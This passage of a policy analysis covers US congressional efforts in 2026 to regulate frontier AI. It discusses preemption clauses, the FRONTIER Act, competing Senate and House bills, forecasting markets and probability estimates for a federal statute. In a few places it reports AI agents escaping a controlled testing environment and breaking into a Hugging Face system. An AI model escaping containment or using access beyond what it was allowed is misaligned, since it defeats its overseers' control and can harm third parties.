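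Bullock wrote that the draft would "almost certainly" have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, a California law that makes developers describe their training data, and Colorado's new statute on automated decisions. Colorado's inclusion is doubtful because its statute mostly regulates companies that use software to make decisions about people, and the draft exempted laws on the use of AI after release. He was less sure about state laws on children's chatbots, such as Idaho's.

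### Bullock's case against the draft

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft's federal rules the best anyone had publicly introduced, but he judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good.

He saw two main benefits. First, the federal government would start the years-long work of building the expertise it will need if AI becomes a serious national security problem. Second, federal regulators could make weak state requirements effective. Illinois requires an audit, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors have reason to compete by being lenient. The draft would have let CAISI set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licenses. In California, the AI company xAI complies with state law by publishing what Bullock calls a barebones framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the draft, the Commerce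 Department could have set a minimum standard.

The draft's enforcement provisions had gaps. CAISI could penalize a company for not hiring an auditor, but Bullock couldn't tell what would happen if the auditor found the company's precautions inadequate. The draft also protected employees who reported violations of federal law, but not those who reported serious dangers that didn't involve a violation.

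He worried most that preemption would block future state laws. He expected AI risks to become more obvious between 2027 and 2029, and states to respond with laws that were politically impossible in 2026. Federal laws are much harder to pass than state laws, so a modest 2026 statute might stay in place long after it had become inadequate. He also thought the politics made no sense, because the draft would have overridden child-safety laws with powerful supporters and given those supporters no federal child-safety rules in return.

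The three-year limit weakens the first of these objections, since states would have regained their powers in 2029 unless Congress acted. But Congress made its temporary overrides on internet taxes and credit reporting permanent, so Bullock had some reason to distrust an expiry date. States would have lost little if they would otherwise have kept copying one another's disclosure laws during those three years.

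Other critics were less interested in fixing the draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gives nothing in return. Her description of the clause is fair, but the draft did offer audits and incident reports in return. One safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

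Bullock proposed a narrower trade, in which Congress would override state rules only on subjects the federal law covered. He thought most of the AI safety community would support or at least tolerate that.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors moved a long way in that direction. On 23 July, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept only the frontier provisions of the June draft and rewrote them. The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

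#### The case for one national standard

The sponsors' main argument for overriding the states was uniformity. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard", and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork". The patchwork was more a fear about the future than a present burden, because only three states had frontier laws and those laws were similar.

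Other sponsors said the need for a bill was urgent. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week, and said the public should hear about such incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, admitted the bill wasn't perfect but wanted one "that can actually pass this Congress". His argument is a better defense of the trade, because it treats preemption as a concession needed to win Republican votes for duties that would otherwise not exist federally. It would fail only if Congress could pass a bill without the override, or couldn't pass any bill.

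#### What the clause covered

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning what they disclose about catastrophic risks, how outsiders audit or verify their handling of those risks, or how they report safety incidents. The bill would expressly preserve state laws on the protection of minors, the use of AI by businesses and individuals, and the states' own purchases, as well as general laws that don't target AI developers.

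The comparison below with the June draft is based on the wording of the two clauses and, for the draft, partly on Bullock's reading. Courts might disagree with any row.

| State rule | Likely effect of the June draft | Likely effect of the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks in California, New York and Illinois | Barred for three years | Barred with no end date |
| Illinois's yearly outside audit | Barred for three years | Barred with no end date |
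| 72-hour incident reports in New York and Illinois | Unclear for incidents after a model's release | Barred with no end date |
| California's rule on describing training data | Barred for three years | Kept, unless the disclosure concerns catastrophic risk |
| Texas's ban on developing AI to make child sexual abuse material | Barred for three years | Kept |
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | Unclear if companies must retrain models to comply | Kept |
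| A future ban on releasing models that lack certain safeguards | Barred for three years | Probably kept |

The July clause was therefore much narrower but had no expiry date. It would have weakened the three existing frontier laws more than the draft would have, because it would have permanently displaced their main provisions.

The July clause covers disclosure, outside checks and incident reports but, surprisingly, doesn't mention safety standards themselves (last row of the table). A state apparently could forbid a developer to release a model without particular safeguards, but couldn't make it publish its test results or require an outside audit to check compliance. A court might also find that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme. The sponsors may not have intended this gap, and a committee could easily have closed it.

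The word "new" is also ambiguous. It could mean obligations that federal law doesn't already impose, or obligations that a state creates after the bill becomes law. Under the second reading, California could argue that its 2025 law survives because it isn't new. The sponsors' promise of a single standard supports the first reading, but courts now tend to follow the plain wording of preemption clauses.

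Some developers would have escaped both state and federal rules. The July bill required only companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a framework. A frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue but only $800 million in AI spending over that period would have to publish a framework under the state laws but not under the bill. The states could no longer require it to, because the ban covers their rules for all AI developers. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

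The preemption clause also has no delayed start, so states would have lost their powers on the day the president signed the bill, while developers would have had up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors.

#### New federal powers

Besides letting the Commerce Department collect reports, the July bill would have let the secretary order a developer to stop training, releasing or even internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last about six weeks, and the developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on fresh findings. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

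The bill would also require all large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they followed their own frameworks. Only the very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a federally licensed organization to judge whether those frameworks were adequate.

#### How critics of the draft responded

*ICYMI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the sponsors narrowed the override after seven weeks of comments. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft because of its preemption clause, then endorsed the bill. Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode called it "meaningfully better" but said important issues remained, in a statement that Trahan's office collected and Capitol Releases republished. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but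 Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the override, and also to the lack of a whistleblower channel.

An endorsement that a sponsor collects is weak evidence of wide support. Public Knowledge's change of position is more informative, because the group had publicly opposed an earlier version and the sponsors then rewrote the part it disliked.

#### The bill in the House

There is no known committee vote on H.R. 9925, so it counts as stalled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Its subheading mentions a measure with transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit rules for developers. That sounds like the FRONTIER Act, but the description is not enough to establish that a committee approved it.

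The House had time for some AI-related bills, since it passed one on the energy costs of data centers on 16 September. No public explanation has come to light for why House leaders left the 11 others waiting. The calendar is probably part of the reason, because the summer recess began soon after Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925 and members then had to campaign for election. Bullock had also noted in July that Obernolte and Trahan were fairly junior and that neither seemed to have their party leaders' support. In the weeks before an election, leaders are also unlikely to want a vote on a bill that divides both parties.

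### The Senate's larger trade

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit their most advanced models to an Energy Department testing program before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. It has no clause overriding state law. Bullock names it as one of the few exceptions to the generally modest federal AI bills.

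A year later, Senate negotiators were drafting a broader bill, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. It would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. This would have been a larger trade than the House bill's, with heavier federal duties and, it seems, a broader limit on the states. No version is known to have been introduced.

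On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own plan. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says the plan rests on six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that it would give the federal government a role in testing models. Cantwell is in line to chair the committee in January, so her plan will matter more than a minority member's usually does.

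Two days later, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrode state law. Some people who usually distrust regulation would now accept a federal AI law on those terms, though few have said how strict its requirements could be.

### Three bills without a ceiling

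Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November that turned the preemption clause into a floor, so states could again go further than the federal rules. Obernolte did not formally support it. Trahan said the two were still talking, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Two more proposals followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

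The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that directly addresses the speed of AI progress. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully involved in developing those models. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. They call the bill the strongest of the three but point out that most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment. The secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would start almost immediately.

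The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest. Hashim and colleagues say it has no binding federal safety standards, so the government wouldn't decide how safe a model must be. It would still be a frontier-AI statute as defined here if it keeps the July bill's binding duties to publish safety frameworks, follow them and undergo audits.

| Proposal | Main duties | Enforcement | Stricter state rules | Sponsors | Stage in early December |
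|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Federal testing before release | Release ban; fines of at least $1 million a day | No clause | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed audits | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Barred for three years on model development | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Discussion draft, since replaced |
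| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July | The same, with duties that rise with company size | Emergency orders; up to $10 million a day for defying one | Barred on three subjects, with no end date | Three Republicans, three Democrats | No known committee vote |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Duty of care | Power to block unsafe models | Barred; exact scope unclear | Unnamed negotiators | Not known to be introduced |
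| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Evaluations by independent organizations | Power to block dangerous models | Stay in force | Trahan (D) | No known committee vote |
| MONITOR Act, December | Federal approval before release | Power to refuse approval | Stay in force | Schiff (D) | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act, December | Federal safety standards; evaluators inside companies | Release blocks; liability for models' actions | Stay in force | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Discussion draft |

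The direction of the change is clear, but its causes are hard to separate. The summer's safety incidents made stronger duties easier to defend, and the November elections changed how much Democrats needed to concede. In June, Trahan needed a Republican partner to get any hearing in a Republican House. By late November, she could expect her party to control the House agenda within weeks.

#### Whether this counts as stripping

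The FRONTIER Act doesn't count as "enacted stripped", the category for bills that became law after Congress removed an override and kept the rest, because none of these bills has become law. Trahan's revision changes only one sponsor's proposal. It also wouldn't have qualified for the earlier count of removed clauses, because neither chamber had passed the clause.

Unless Congress acts, H.R. 9925 will lapse on 3 January with its ceiling still in it, and will then count as dead. If Trahan reintroduces the November text in 2027 and it becomes law unchanged, it could be classified either as the July proposal with the override stripped by a sponsor or as a new bill that never had one. The choice matters little for a forecast, because either way Congress would have passed federal duties without barring stricter state rules. None of the technology laws examined earlier is a clear example of that.

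Conversely, negotiations can turn a bill that lets states set stricter rules into one that bars them from doing so, as happened with the children's safety bill between the Senate's 2024 text and the House's 2025 version.

### Bargaining in 2027

With Democrats controlling both chambers, their committee chairs and party leaders will choose which AI bills get hearings and votes. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think Democratic control could lead to a federal standard, but don't expect it to end the variety of state laws.

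In 2025 and 2026 Republicans needed Democratic votes to reach the Senate's 60-vote threshold and override state law, so Democrats could ask for federal duties in return or refuse to deal. In 2027 Democrats will be the ones who need votes from the other party, to impose federal duties, and Republicans can ask for an override in exchange. The floors in the November and December bills are therefore better understood as an opening position than as settled terms.

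Republicans won't all ask for the same thing. Hawley has co-sponsored a strict testing bill that doesn't limit state laws, and Maloy has backed one in the House. Marsha Blackburn helped remove the 2025 moratorium but said she would accept an override of state law once federal protections were in place. A bill might win a few Republican votes without limiting the states at all, but reaching 60 Senate votes that way would be much harder. The July clause on three subjects is an obvious compromise because members of both parties have already sponsored it.

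#### A possible veto

President Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, so many Republicans would have to vote against him. Sponsors therefore have to negotiate with the White House as well as with Senate Republicans.

His record gives reasons to expect either response. He pressed for an override of state AI laws in 2025 and again in the March framework. A bill that added federal duties but left every stricter state law in force would not give him that override. But his administration has since restricted the release of a frontier model, so it could not consistently object to federal control in principle. There is no known explicit threat to veto any of the three bills. He might also sign a bill he disliked if it passed soon after a serious AI incident.

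The July bill also made its emergency orders the only way that any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would value that protection against improvised orders. But a president who has been using other powers might veto the bill over this provision or demand its removal before signing.

### White House oversight of model releases

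While Congress was drafting bills, the executive branch began to supervise AI model releases without new legislation. An executive order in June set up a voluntary program in which developers share certain frontier models with the government before release. The National Security Agency leads the program and tests what the models can do in a cyberattack.

On 12 June the administration went further and used export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Bullock says that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. He calls the legal basis potentially questionable and objects that the company got no due process.

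By December the White House was setting broader requirements. A body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

This oversight could substitute for a statute. If the government can already delay a dangerous release, members of Congress may feel less pressure to settle a hard argument over state law. The administration also keeps more freedom by acting alone, since a statute would bring deadlines, published findings and court review. Bullock warned in July that without legislation the executive branch would handle serious AI risks case by case, on doubtful legal authority and increasingly as a security matter.

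The White House deadline could also make a statute easier to pass, because companies that have hired auditors to meet it would lose less from a law that requires audits. Similarly, food manufacturers that already planned nationwide labels lost less from the 2016 labeling law. Developers might ask for a statute because it could protect them from sudden orders like the one in June.

They would also have reason to want one because the White House can't cancel state law on its own. A company that satisfies the SI Force will still have to meet New York's and Illinois's requirements, most of which start the day after the auditor deadline. Only Congress can offer developers both predictable federal rules and relief from stricter state ones, and Republicans can still make that relief a condition of their votes.

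## The odds of a federal frontier-AI statute by a given year

A single probability that Congress will "regulate AI" isn't much use, because a law that frees developers from state rules would differ greatly from one that leaves those rules alone. Four events need separate estimates:

- Congress passes a frontier-AI statute of any kind.
- Congress passes one with a ceiling, which bars at least some stricter state rules.
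- Congress passes one with a floor, or with no clause on state law, so stricter state rules survive.
- Congress overrides state AI laws without placing safety duties on frontier developers, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

The chance of any statute is the chance of one with a ceiling plus the chance of one without. An override without duties could happen before a statute or instead of one. Most published forecasts combine several of these events, and some include actions that don't need Congress.

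### What forecasting questions count

Some forecasting platforms combine the probabilities that volunteers submit. Others are markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Each question has resolution rules that define what counts as a yes.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the U.S. federal government would enact legislation that substantively regulates artificial intelligence, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. To count, a law had to mention AI expressly and create binding requirements, such as safety or transparency standards, banned uses, or enforcement powers. RAND excluded executive orders, research funding and agency rules under existing law. A ban on one use of AI could have counted even if it placed no duty on frontier developers.

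Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covers 2026. According to the summary in Manifold's copy of the question, which has the same title, a requirement counts only if it depends on a model's general capability. This excludes rules for particular uses or audiences, which brings the question closer to a frontier-AI statute. But the president could also satisfy it without a statute, by signing a binding order.

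Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* resolves to yes only if a statute bans creating or releasing certain models, limits training, bans certain uses, or mandates human oversight. A federal copy of California's frontier law might not qualify, because requirements to publish a safety framework and report incidents aren't among those provisions. The betting exchange Kalshi has similar rules, reproduced in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, but also counts restrictions on foreign AI products, so its market could resolve to yes if Congress banned Chinese chatbots.

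Two other questions concern state law. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* counts any statute that expressly overrides some state AI regulation or penalizes states for it, even if the statute creates no federal duties. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) required only that the Senate pass a bill with a moratorium on state AI regulation, and a moratorium imposed as a funding condition would have counted.

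Applying these rules to four invented measures shows how little the questions overlap.

| Question | Federal copy of California's law, with a floor | Moratorium without federal duties | Ban on companion chatbots for children | Binding executive order on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Polymarket | Doubtful | No | Yes | No |
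| Manifold, preemption | No | Yes | Only if it overrides state AI rules | No |
| Good Judgment Open | No | Yes, if the Senate passes it by reconciliation | No | No |

None of the five isolates a frontier-AI statute, and none separates ceilings from floors.

### How the forecasts have done

In January 2025, 25 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* put the chance of passage before 2026 at 65%. That forecast had fallen to 5% by August, when it was listed beside Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), and to 1% by November, when it was listed beside Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* requirements survive (2025). No official resolution has been found. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had become law in May, so the low later forecasts suggest that forecasters didn't think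 it counted. The similar RAND question resolved no, with a final crowd forecast of 1%.

If the Metaculus question also resolved no, the January forecast of 65% was poor. Its squared error, a common penalty for forecasts, would be 0.42, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast whatever the outcome.

The final forecasts were much better, but they were also much easier to make. Good Judgment Open's last crowd forecast for the Senate moratorium was 3%, unchanged over the previous month. The question opened on 6 June 2025 and the Senate struck the moratorium on 1 July, so that month must have ended after the vote. By then, forecasters only had to judge whether the Senate would try again before the end of the year. In Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), 61 people traded on whether the original House provision would become law, and that market also resolved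 no.

Few traders are behind the available prices for later dates, and the prices are all at least four months old.

- *Preemption by 3 January 2027.* The price was 38% in November 2025, with six traders, in an earlier copy of Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* By March 2026 it was 24%, with 13.
- *An AI safety bill before 2027.* Polymarket had this at 28% on 14 May 2026. On 3 June the price was 9%, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* The total amount traded had risen only from about $98,000 to $99,000, so a few small bets may have moved it. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* counts 597 traders.
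- *AI regulation by 1 January 2027.* Kalshi's price was 32% in March 2026.
- *A safety statute or executive order in 2026.* In July, 820 Metaculus forecasters put this at 21%.
- *Mandatory safety checks by 20 January 2029.* Metaculus forecasters gave 35% in August 2025 and 25% that November. An executive order or agency regulation would count.
- *A moratorium on most state AI regulation before 2030.* The price was 34% in December 2025, with five traders, in Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* be in place. Some court rulings and executive actions could count.
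- *A statute displacing California's frontier law by November 2028.* Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* stood at 50% with one trader, which is almost no information.

Small markets can also be badly wrong without anyone correcting them. In February 2026, Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* implied a 71% chance that Congress would increase liability for harms caused by AI by January 2027, and a 26% chance that it would restrict models above a certain size. With a month left, neither measure is known to have passed either chamber.

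The Metaculus question for 2026 could resolve yes through an executive order, without any action by Congress. Trump's June order set up a voluntary process for reviewing models before release (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*), which asked companies for up to 30 days (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). A second order and an accord with the industry followed in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding, so even its deadline for hiring auditors creates no legal duty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The question could resolve yes if Trump made those promises mandatory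 by executive order before New Year.

### The rule of succession

The simplest estimate starts from the failure of general privacy bills in 13 completed Congresses. It would be rash to conclude from 13 failures that success is impossible. The 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way around this. Suppose that before the first attempt, every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. After *N* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt also fails is then

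(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2).

The chance of *k* further failures in a row is a product of such fractions. Most of the terms cancel, leaving (*N* + 1) / (*N* + *k* + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next *k* attempts is therefore

*k* / (*N* + *k* + 1).

With 13 failures, this gives a probability of 1/15, or about 7%, for one Congress and 2/16, or 12.5%, for two. If the current Congress also fails, the figures drop to about 6% and 12%.

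The formula is exact, but the choice of *N* isn't.

| Failures counted | *N* | Next Congress | Next two Congresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General privacy laws since 1975 | 25 | 4% | 7% |
| Since 1999 | 13 | 7% | 12.5% |
| Since 2009 | 8 | 10% | 18% |
| Since 2019 | 3 | 20% | 33% |
| Frontier-AI bills only, since about 2023 | 1 | 33% | 50% |

The estimates in the bottom row come almost entirely from Laplace's starting assumption, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, adds half of each. With 13 failures, it gives about 4% for one Congress and 7% for two, roughly half the estimates from Laplace's assumption.

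Privacy legislation is also an imperfect comparison. A frontier-AI statute could bind far fewer companies, and the 13 failures mostly reflect how rarely general privacy bills got out of committee. Frontier-AI bills should get out of committee more easily in 2027, because their supporters will run the committees. Seven percent is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the odds are probably higher given what is known about the next Congress.

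### A bill's path through the next Congress

Another method is to estimate the probability that a bill clears each step and multiply the estimates. Each probability below is a judgment that assumes the bill has cleared the previous step. The low and high columns show how much reasonable people could differ.

| Step in 2027–2028 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A House committee approves a frontier-AI bill | 60% | 75% | 85% |
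| The House passes it | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| The Senate passes a version, with 60 votes to end debate | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| The chambers agree, and the president signs or Congress overrides his veto | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| All four | 4% | 11% | 26% |

Committee approval is the most plausible step. Even in the Republican House, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act, with new language on containing AI systems (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Democrats will control the committees from January, and Hashim and colleagues describe a series in which Lori Trahan argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver AI safeguards.

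House passage is less certain. A bill can clear committee and still wait for a floor vote, as the 11 bills that Saxena counted in September show. Democratic leaders may be more eager to schedule such votes, but their members disagree about preemption, and an override acceptable to Republicans could lose Democratic support.

The Senate is the hardest step, since Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60. Some Republicans are interested. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their testing bill. But the same month, the Senate blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to build in a way for humans to shut down an AI system. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*,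 describes the bill as one of several bipartisan or Republican efforts that had made no progress. A licensing system looks much harder to pass, given that the Senate blocked a shutdown requirement at the height of public alarm.

Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. His vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But a bill with enough Republican support to reach 60 Senate votes would probably contain something the White House wants, so the middle estimate for the last step is 65% and not much lower.

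Outside observers have been pessimistic about the chances of a federal statute. Before the elections, the Institute for Law & AI thought the push for a deal would most likely produce nothing. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) gave a federal standard "long odds" that year. An 11% chance is consistent with both assessments.

#### Duties inside a larger bill

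The chain leaves out duties that reach the president as part of a defense authorization or spending bill. This route needs its own estimate, because about a third of the preemptions enacted in 1999–2000 had no evident earlier version among committee-approved bills.

A small law could count as a frontier-AI statute. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain a way to suspend them. Enacting that duty alone would be enough, as would a short requirement to report serious incidents. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct a federal agency to write standards and guidelines for tracking AI agents, but it wouldn't count without a duty on developers to follow them.

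A rider that adds duties has a better chance than the 2025 attempts to override state law did, since Democrats will help manage the next two defense bills and some Republicans already support narrow safety duties. The defense bill is also attracting AI proposals beyond preemption, such as an antitrust exemption that senators sought in this year's bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

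Must-pass status offers some protection against a veto too. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it didn't repeal Section 230, the liability shield for websites. Congress overrode him within ten days. Members who would uphold his veto of a separate AI bill might not uphold a veto that also blocked a defense authorization.

Still, a bill's managers can drop a rider as soon as it threatens the bill's passage, and a defense bill can carry only a limited number of contested clauses. A 15% chance over two years seems reasonable, with a range of 5% to 25%.

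Together, the two routes give a probability of 1 − (0.89 × 0.85), or about 24%. As a rough check, a 75% chance of committee approval times the 29% rate from committee to law gives 22%. The two results are close partly by luck, since the 29% comes from 1999–2000, but at least the middle estimates don't imply that AI bills are much more likely to become law than past bills with preemption clauses.

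### Laws that follow disasters

Privacy bills rarely followed a catastrophe. Supporters of AI legislation might prefer to compare it with laws that Congress passed after a visible disaster or scandal made delay hard to defend.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a good example of a scandal getting a bill through Congress when the text was ready. The energy company Enron put accounting reform on the agenda when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after using misleading accounts to hide its debts. The House passed a mild bill in April. A stronger one, by Senator Paul Sarbanes, got through the Senate Banking Committee on 18 June, but its prospects on the floor were uncertain until a second scandal a week later, when the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97–0 on 15 July, and President Bush signed the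 final act on 30 July.

The next table lists well-known corporate or industrial failures since 1984. A "yes" means that within two years Congress placed new binding duties on companies to address the problem.

| Disaster or scandal | New duties within two years? | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Bhopal gas leak, December 1984 | Yes | Required chemical plants to disclose hazardous substances and releases, after 22 months |
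| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 1989 | Yes | Passed the Oil Pollution Act after 17 months |
| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Yes | Passed Sarbanes-Oxley after 8 months |
| Sago mine explosion, January 2006 | Yes | Tightened mine emergency rules after 5 months |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Yes | Passed the Dodd-Frank Act after 22 months |
| Upper Big Branch mine explosion, April 2010 | No | A safety bill failed in the House; listed companies had to disclose violations to investors |
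| *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, April 2010 | No | The House passed a drilling-safety bill; the Senate didn't vote |
| Equifax breach, September 2017 | No | Required free credit freezes, but no general security or notice rules |
| Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, March 2018 | No | Held hearings |
| Second Boeing 737 MAX crash, March 2019 | Yes | Reformed aircraft certification inside a spending bill after 21 months |
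| Colonial Pipeline cyberattack, May 2021 | Yes | Required critical industries to report cyber incidents, inside a spending bill, after 10 months |
| East Palestine train derailment, February 2023 | No | A Senate committee approved a rail-safety bill |
| Failure of Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | No | A Senate committee approved a bill on executives' pay |

Congress acted in seven of the 13 cases, or 54%. That is probably too high as a general rate, because people remember a disaster better when a famous law followed it. All five cases before 2010 produced a law, which is a reason to suspect this bias in the list. Only two of the eight cases since then did, or 25%. Adding the 2012 meningitis outbreak from contaminated drugs, which led to a law on compounding pharmacies and drug tracking a year later, would raise the overall rate to 57% and the rate since 2010 to 33%.

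The Sago mine explosion, which killed 12 people, led to a new safety law, but the Upper Big Branch explosion, which killed 29, did not. The number of deaths alone therefore doesn't decide whether Congress passes a law. Divided government doesn't decide it either, since four of the seven laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley and the Oil Pollution Act, passed when one party held the White House and the other held at least one chamber.

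Laws in this class have also left states more room to regulate. None of the seven mainly served to limit what states could require, and the chemical, oil-spill and consumer-finance laws expressly let states go further. Members of Congress had argued about a general law on oil-spill liability since the 1970s, partly over whether it should override state law. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, Congress settled the dispute by leaving states free to impose stricter liability.

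#### Whether 2026 already was the disaster

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled testing environment and broke into a system at Hugging Face, an AI company. An Anthropic researcher later resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. By September, some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

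Congress didn't pass any frontier-AI statute. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the elections had almost gone, though a few senators were still trying.

The July incident seems closer to Enron than to WorldCom, since it has led to bills and urgency but not yet to votes. It may put less pressure on Congress than Enron did, because thousands of Enron employees lost their jobs and savings. The outages that hit airlines, banks and email in November affected far more people, but Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said an investigation had found no cyberattack or coordinated foreign operation. Those outages will help an AI bill much less if nobody can show that AI caused them.

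A new disaster in 2027 or 2028 could lead Congress to pass a law. This estimate assumes a 40% chance of a disaster that causes deaths or very large losses and that investigators clearly trace to a frontier model. The table suggests that such a disaster would have a 25% to 54% chance of producing a law within two years, and the estimate uses 40%. But many of those laws would miss a January 2029 deadline. If the disaster is equally likely in any month of the next Congress and the delays match the seven above, only about 38% of the resulting laws would pass before that Congress ends. Because bills are already written this time, half seems fairer. A disaster would then have a 20% chance of producing a law in time, so the chance of both the disaster and the law is 8% (40% × 20%).

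### Combining the routes

The estimates in the rest of this section are this reference's own calculation. For January 2029, there are three routes: a separate bill (11%), duties inside a must-pass bill (15%), and a response to a new disaster (8%). The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.89 × 0.85 × 0.92) ≈ 30%.

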